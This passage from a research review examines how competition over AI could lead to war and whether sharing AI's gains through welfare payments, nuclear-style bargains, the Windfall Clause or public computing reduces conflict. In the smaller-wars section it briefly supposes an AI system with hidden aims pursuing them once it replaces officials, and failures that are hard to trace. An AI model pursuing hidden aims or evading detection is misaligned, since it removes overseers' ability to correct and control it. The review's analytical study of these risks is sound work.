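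Experts thought countermeasures would more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competition but reduce the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One wrote that concentrated power is especially hard to address because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But the survey did not specify any countermeasures, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

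The 18% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes other than war. The study counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts have no track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

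Very few of the experts were in the countries likely to have the least access to AI. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in Europe or North America, three were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa.

### When a state might attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used neither players nor a panel. The two RAND researchers identified what makes a preventive attack tempting and applied this to three scenarios involving AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their four factors:

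- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the shift in power will be irreversible and leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them. They must also believe that force can prevent that shift without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

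These conditions are hard to meet together. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. A rival's nuclear weapons also make it hard to believe that an attack would stay limited. Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

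An attack that requires a leader to hold several beliefs at once may seem less likely than it is. Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of holding each of four necessary beliefs. If the beliefs were unrelated, the chance of holding all four would be about 13%. But a leader who expects AGI to transform the economy will probably also expect it to transform war. If the four beliefs always came together, the chance would be 60%.

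Clark thinks the outcome probably depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI at all. Advisers who explain to officials how powerful AI might become could help them prepare for it but also make them more willing to attack. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. Their doubts make an attack less likely for now, but an American breakthrough could quickly change their minds.

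Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less rewarding by spreading AI work across several well-protected data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. But more sites could give thieves more places to steal a model from, so the sites would need protection against theft as well as bombing.

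### Smaller wars

Kempkey and colleagues challenge the assumption that only a war between great powers matters much for catastrophic AI risk. They ask whether smaller wars, including civil and proxy wars, could be at least a tenth as important. The three researchers reviewed the literature and historical cases, then stated their judgements using a British intelligence scale that assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely".

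Their first model estimates the risk that a smaller war leads directly to a great-power war:

risk = rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers in this formula, but an invented example shows how it works. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose there are 60 a year, great powers take opposing sides in 10% of them, 5% of those escalate into a dangerous crisis, and diplomats fail to calm 10% of the crises. The risk of a great-power war is then 3% a year. If AI raised each of the three percentages by half, the risk would rise to about 10%. If each percentage were half the assumed figure, the risk would be about 0.4%. Modest errors in each factor can therefore change the result greatly.

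No proxy war in the Cold War became a direct great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded, not to low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly and deny responsibility for what their allies did. Autonomous weapons could leave less time and make denials less believable. AI could also help manage crises, so harm is not certain. Kempkey and colleagues rate this route as "somewhat likely" to increase the risk.

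A second model covers indirect effects by multiplying three factors: how much smaller wars destabilise relations, the usual rate of great-power crises, and the share of those crises that become wars. Disinformation could raise the first factor by making it harder for governments to trust what they hear in a crisis. Smaller wars also let armies test AI weapons and share what they learn, which could speed up an arms race even if no great power joins the fighting.

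Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk of terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack. People learn practical skills in war zones that they cannot easily learn online. For example, Mexican cartels made five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. However, Kempkey and colleagues point out that so far human skill has spread, rather than knowledge of AI.

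They describe three speculative routes to loss of control over AI: pressure to deploy untested systems, AI gaining more power, and failures becoming harder to detect. They do not construct a formula for this risk because they think it would give a false impression of precision.

If AI took over work from officials, a system with hidden aims would have more opportunity to pursue them. But if AI only assisted officials who still supervised it, the risk could be much smaller or even fall. When many people and AI systems interact in a war, it may also be hard to find and stop the system that caused a failure, though better monitoring, including by AI, could offset this.

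All three routes start with a war that may have nothing to do with AI, so they are relevant to whether conflict leads to less careful use of AI, but not to whether uneven access causes conflict.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the case for treating smaller wars as much less important is weak, at least for great-power war and terrorism. They give good reasons to study smaller wars, but they do not estimate the size of the effects or the risk from great-power conflict, so they cannot show whether the risks are within a factor of ten of each other.

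Risk assessments in this field commonly multiply several factors. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the American think tank FAS, drew on workshops with more than 300 people and defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. It notes that AI could increase all three at once, and that poor oversight of a powerful AI system could turn a vulnerability into a threat. Analysts who estimate each factor separately could therefore miss changes that affect them all.

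### What agreement between the methods is worth

Intelligence Rising, RAND's exercise and the Delphi study all portray racing as a serious danger, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence that it is one. Intelligence Rising assumes something like a race, RAND's scenario explicitly includes one, and the Delphi study's definition of competitive dynamics included the release of unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues also cite Armstrong and colleagues' race model to explain why developers neglect precautions. Experts who knew that model may have had it in mind when they answered the survey, so their answers may partly repeat the theory instead of testing it.

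Some people also worked on more than one of these studies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes contributions from Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the resilience strategy, and James Fearon, whose work helped establish the theory of preventive war. Joel Predd, who co-wrote the report on RAND's exercise, helped edit the collection. The studies could therefore share blind spots, though this overlap does not make any of them wrong. The Delphi method has a similar limitation, because participants read each other's reasons, which clears up misunderstandings but makes their final answers less independent.

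RAND's exercise gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's view that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage makes leaders more aggressive. Participants were free to recommend restraint, and those who emphasised safety did. But participants who were already hawkish may have been more likely to believe in such an advantage. RAND could test this by telling half the groups, chosen at random, that a rival could copy AGI within months, and telling the other half that the lead would last for decades.

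The methods differ on who would attack. In Intelligence Rising, governments that are falling behind do so, whereas Burdette and Demelash think a state with a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to attack. The game may exaggerate the danger from governments that are behind, because a losing team has little reason not to gamble. A state with a monopoly might also have better weapons and a great deal to lose by waiting. A weaker state would attack because it fears a rival's greater ability to build AI. A state with a monopoly would attack to keep that advantage, so helping its rivals catch up could make war more likely.

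## Whether sharing the gains reduces conflict

If uneven gains from AI cause conflict, sharing those gains should reduce it. Nobody has yet shared AI's gains on a large scale, but two older kinds of scheme offer a test of the claim. Governments have long compensated workers who lose their jobs, and nuclear powers have given other countries civilian technology in return for not building nuclear weapons. If such a scheme failed to reduce conflict, that would not refute the claim, because the scheme might have given too little or given it to the wrong people.

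### Income, use and the means to build

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that AI companies and the states that host them could share: the money AI brings in, the use of AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips, data and skilled staff. Each would affect conflict differently. An American company that wanted to help Kenya, for example, could send part of its profits to Kenyan households, give Kenyan clinics free use of its models, or help to build a data centre where Kenyan engineers could train their own models. Payments and free models would leave Kenya dependent on the company. A data centre would reduce that dependence, but a large enough one would also add a competitor to the race to build advanced AI.

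| What others receive | Grievance or fear it could ease | Stakes of losing a race | Number of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Resentment over who earns from AI | Lower, if the payments continue after somebody wins | Unchanged, unless recipients spend the money on chips |
| Use of models | Lack of good tools, but not resentment of owners | Somewhat lower, if nobody can cut off access | Mostly unchanged, though open-weight models can help others to build |
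| Means to build | A government's fear of depending on others | Lower, since the loser keeps some ability of its own | Higher, if the means are enough for a frontier model |

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, safety falls when either enmity or the number of competitors rises. This makes income the safest thing to share, because sharing it can reduce enmity without adding competitors. But the governments most likely to fight over AI are those that fear a rival's ability to build it, and sharing income does little to remove that fear.

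### Welfare payments and the far right

Vlandas and Halikiopoulou's *Welfare state policies and far right party support* finds, using seven rounds of the European Social Survey in 14 western European countries, that unemployed people are less likely to vote for the far right where unemployment benefits are generous. At the lowest level of benefits, an unemployed person had almost a 25% predicted chance of voting for the far right, compared with less than 15% for an employed person. At the highest level, their predicted chances were indistinguishable. These predictions are far above the radical right's average support of about 5% in Anelli and colleagues' data, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the percentages.

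Sick pay and disability benefits showed a similar pattern. Both permanent and temporary workers were less likely to vote for the far right where dismissal rules were strict. The evidence on minimum wages was weaker, since low-paid workers did not differ significantly from others in the full sample.

These findings are all correlations. Countries with generous benefits may also have stronger unions or different party systems, and Vlandas and Halikiopoulou had no instrumental variable to separate these influences from the effect of benefits. They did not test the effect of automation, but called for research on the workers it affects.

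*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) pooled 20 rounds of an international survey to compare how workers exposed to technological change voted in countries that differed in their use of early retirement, public services and labour regulation. These workers were more likely than others to vote for right-wing populists, and also for the mainstream left. Compensation made little difference. Where spending and regulation did matter, they were associated with more populist voting among the affected workers, on both the left and the right. Governments may spend more where the losses are worse, which could make compensation look harmful when it is not.

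Who gets the money may explain the two studies' conflicting results. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) describes research by Kurer on people in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those who kept their jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right, while those who lost or left them tended to support left-wing parties or stop voting. Unemployment benefits go only to people who are out of work, so they could miss most of the workers whom automation pushes to the right, such as an office clerk who keeps her job while her department shrinks.

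She might also want the status that comes with work, which benefits cannot provide. Gingrich argues that compensation works less well for automation than it did for globalisation because workers risk losing status as well as income. This fits the evidence that many people value work for more than its pay.

Giving workers some control may help more than giving them money. *It's the robots, stupid?*, a study of 20 European countries between 2012 and 2018, found that workers at high risk of automation were more likely to vote against the government. The tendency was weaker among those with permanent contracts, higher education or co-determination rights, which give employees a legal say in how their company is run. These workers may also be better off in other ways, which could explain the difference, and voting against a government is not the same as voting for populists. If having a say does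 reduce discontent more than money does, part of the grievance is about who decides how AI is introduced at work.

Politicians may also be offering the wrong kind of help. In research covering 24 OECD countries, Busemeyer and Tober argue that people who see technology as a serious threat to their jobs prefer unemployment benefits to retraining, because they would need money immediately. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, politicians proposed training about nine times as often as compensation.

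### Cash and political attitudes

A randomised trial gives cleaner evidence than these surveys, though about a different kind of payment. OpenResearch, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman according to the podcast WITHpod, studied the effects of giving low-income Americans money with no conditions. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that 1,000 people got $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. The larger payment had no effect on political participation, and political preferences largely stayed the same. The trial was big enough to rule out effects as large as the usual gap in turnout between richer and poorer people.

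A longer summary of the trial in *New Research* mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government help. This gives some reason to doubt that a basic income would make people more accepting of a future without jobs.

However, the recipients had not necessarily lost work to a machine, and the money was a gift from a nonprofit, not a share of anyone's profits. The researchers note that studies of government payments found different results. People might feel differently about AI companies if everyone were entitled to a dividend from them. Payments could also prevent unrest without changing anyone's opinions because, in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, citizens with higher incomes have more to lose from a revolt.

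A national version paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year.

### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to share a dangerous technology safely. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. But peaceful and military programmes need many of the same skills and materials. A power reactor produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb.

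The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that civilian nuclear help had spread nuclear weapons. Using data on more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, he found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced threats to their security. The Rising Powers Initiative lists some of the cases from his later book, including American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986. It is hard to tell whether the help led to the weapons programmes, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help.

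Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), disputed the link between nuclear power and the pursuit of weapons. He counted reactors instead of agreements, because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued a bomb.

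Miller found that from 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for other countries. Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for the others, but the higher figure is based on only about four weapons programmes. Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as wealth and industry, and none showed a clear link. Because there were so few weapons programmes, the models could have missed a moderate effect.

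Miller thinks nuclear power makes building a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Reactors attract inspectors and spies, and a country that relies on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. Suppliers later strengthened this effect by requiring inspections at all of a recipient's nuclear sites, including those they had not supplied. The United States adopted this rule in 1978, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992.

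Fuhrmann and Miller could both be largely right if knowledge and fuel-making technology spread nuclear weapons but reactors running on imported fuel do not. Miller cites studies linking weapons programmes to sensitive nuclear assistance and to technical aid with the fuel cycle. But this explanation is incomplete, because Fuhrmann also found a link between weapons programmes and agreements on nuclear power.

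The United States has tried to share nuclear power without spreading the ability to make nuclear fuel. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up making fuel in return for American cooperation, and Taiwan later accepted similar terms. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* calls this arrangement the "Gold Standard". An AI version would give countries reliable use of advanced models if they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. It would be harder to police, because the same chips can run a model for hospitals or help train a new one. The supplier also loses its leverage over a country that has downloaded an open-weight model, because that country does not need a new delivery every year.

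Suppliers' motives are another problem. Fuhrmann found, in research summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, that countries gave nuclear help mainly to strengthen allies, build ties with their enemies' enemies and support fellow democracies. If AI powers do the same, the help will go to their friends rather than to the rivals with most reason to fear them.

Sharing can even invite an attack. An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the nuclear programmes that states targeted were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. A country that received AI chips for its universities might struggle to convince a nervous neighbour that it would use them for nothing else.

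### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The shareholders of a successful company would therefore pay. The amount depends on the company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world product | Share of that part it gives away |
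|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion. It pays 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion.

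That is a huge donation but less than a tenth of the profit. It would come to about $49 a year each if shared among ten billion people, or about $700 each if shared among the roughly 700 million people now in extreme poverty. That sum could transform their lives, but it would do much less for an American accountant who had lost her job.

A pledge to share windfall profits is easiest for a company to make when it thinks such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that for a company with a 1% chance of a windfall, the pledge would have an expected cost of about $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. American courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could have known at the time, so shareholders would struggle to overturn the pledge later. But a company that put its chances at 20% would face an expected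 cost of about $13 billion on the same assumptions, and its directors would find the pledge much harder to justify.

A pledge could also slow the race, at least in theory. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Let e be enmity, τ the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d how bad a company considers those donations, from 0 (as good as winning the prize itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Companies then behave as if their enmity were

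e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose two companies have an enmity of 1 and know nothing about anyone's capability. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 50%. If they pledge half the prize to causes they value fully, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 and they take every precaution. If they value the causes only half as much, so that d is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 25%. The pledge's effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of causes. If the companies consider the donations as bad as a disaster, the pledge has no effect on safety.

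The payments that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are probably too small to make the race much safer. In their $5 trillion example, the company gives away about 9.8% of its profit. Even if both companies fully valued the causes that received the money, the chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to about 45%. A higher rate would make the race safer but also make companies less willing to sign.

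Bova and colleagues are fairly optimistic that companies would join and keep a pledge to share the gains. In their model, companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. They suggest the pledge should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up an advantage alone. However, a single refusal, perhaps by a company in a rival country, would then stop the scheme.

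A winner might also refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about accounting tricks and deliberate evasion, and Bova and colleagues add that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A tax would be compulsory, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it might be better overall. They favour a voluntary pledge partly because it needs no political majority and could send money across borders, while national tax revenue is usually spent at home.

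Another reason to spread the profits, according to Seger and colleagues, is that generative AI gets much of its value from work people have already done. Authors have gone to court over the use of their work, and paying them for it might answer their complaint better than charity would, because it would recognise that the companies owed them something.

### Sharing between countries

In most proposals for international sharing, frontier AI states and their companies pay. Dennis and colleagues describe motives ranging from reducing poverty to winning allies. Trump administration officials, for example, have promoted American AI abroad as a way to limit adversaries' influence. A self-interested supplier may be more reliable than a generous one, as long as its interests stay the same.

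Rich countries could also offer benefits in return for safety commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan in which states would need certification and would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that broke the rules would lose access to technology and markets, which makes its promise to follow them more credible. The supplier's promise to keep providing access is less credible, because a political change in Washington or Beijing could end the arrangement at any time. The Trump administration, for example, dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

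An international body might be more dependable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would pool members' money to buy or develop AI and distribute it to people the market serves badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project to develop advanced AI under a treaty, with a mechanism for dividing the benefits among member states. Countries that would otherwise have no part in developing advanced AI would gain some influence. But a joint project reduces the number of competitors only if the United States and China stop building frontier models outside it; otherwise it adds another.

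The strongest objection to sharing advanced AI is that wider access can do harm. Dennis and colleagues warn that it could put dangerous systems in more hands and intensify the race. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and cut off a user who asks for help with a weapon. But it could also cut off a whole country, so recipients remain dependent on the supplier, and Dennis and colleagues note that powerful states could use this control for coercion. Releasing the model's parameters would remove that dependence, but the company could then no longer filter requests or withdraw access if things went wrong.

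Some kinds of help largely avoid this problem. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for purposes such as health and education. A better electricity supply for a rural school does not help anybody train a frontier model, but it also does not reassure a defence ministry that fears such a model.

Schemes to spread the use of AI may be unnecessary where markets already do so. ChatGPT and its main competitors are available in most countries, and prices are falling quickly. Markets spread the ownership and profits of AI much less readily, so this objection is weaker against schemes to share those.

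### Public computing and "adopt, adapt, advance"

Countries can also pay for their own share. The Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes governments building cloud computing, large datasets and AI models as public infrastructure. Taxpayers fund it, and universities or small firms could use machines they could not afford themselves.

The World Bank sets out three levels of ambition for developing countries. They can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages and needs, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the data centres behind them. Each level costs more than the one before. The Bank thinks adapting will bring the largest benefits and that advancing is unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. It recommends what it calls "small AI", cheap tools that can work through text messages or voice calls where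 electricity and internet connections are poor.

A $100 million national computing centre would hardly make the race to build advanced AI more dangerous. Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure in a day, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. The money would be enough to adapt an open model to Swahili or Bengali, but nowhere near enough to compete at the frontier.

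A government that owns its computers does not have to trust a foreign company to keep serving it, but it still depends on imported chips. Its promise of access at home can also fail. Ministers may cut the budget after an election or reserve the computers for favoured firms, and a public facility that served only insiders would give everyone else a new grievance. The World Bank advises building national systems that can work with several suppliers, which offers some protection against foreign pressure but none against budget cuts or favouritism.

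### Promises that come too late

The timing of an offer to share the gains affects whether anyone believes it. While several companies or countries could still win, each has reason to want the winner to share, because it may lose. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from agreeing to share, and the others have less power to make it do so. Citizens face the same problem with an elite that offers money only when it fears a revolt. Some AI companies are already far ahead of most of the world, so the best time for a pledge may have passed, even if the leaders are still close to each other.

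Handing over assets now is more convincing than promising money later. Dennis and colleagues include shares in AI companies among the possible forms of benefit sharing. A public fund that held 5% of OpenAI at its reported valuation of $1.4 trillion would own about $70 billion of shares, or roughly $270 for each American adult. This amount would not replace anyone's salary, but the shares would grow in value if the company came to dominate the economy, which is when people would need them most. Shares also carry little risk of misuse, because they give owners income and perhaps a vote, but not a copy of the model.

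Shares in AI companies are less reassuring between rival states. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have to assume that the US government could also freeze a Chinese stake in an American AI company, most likely during a crisis.
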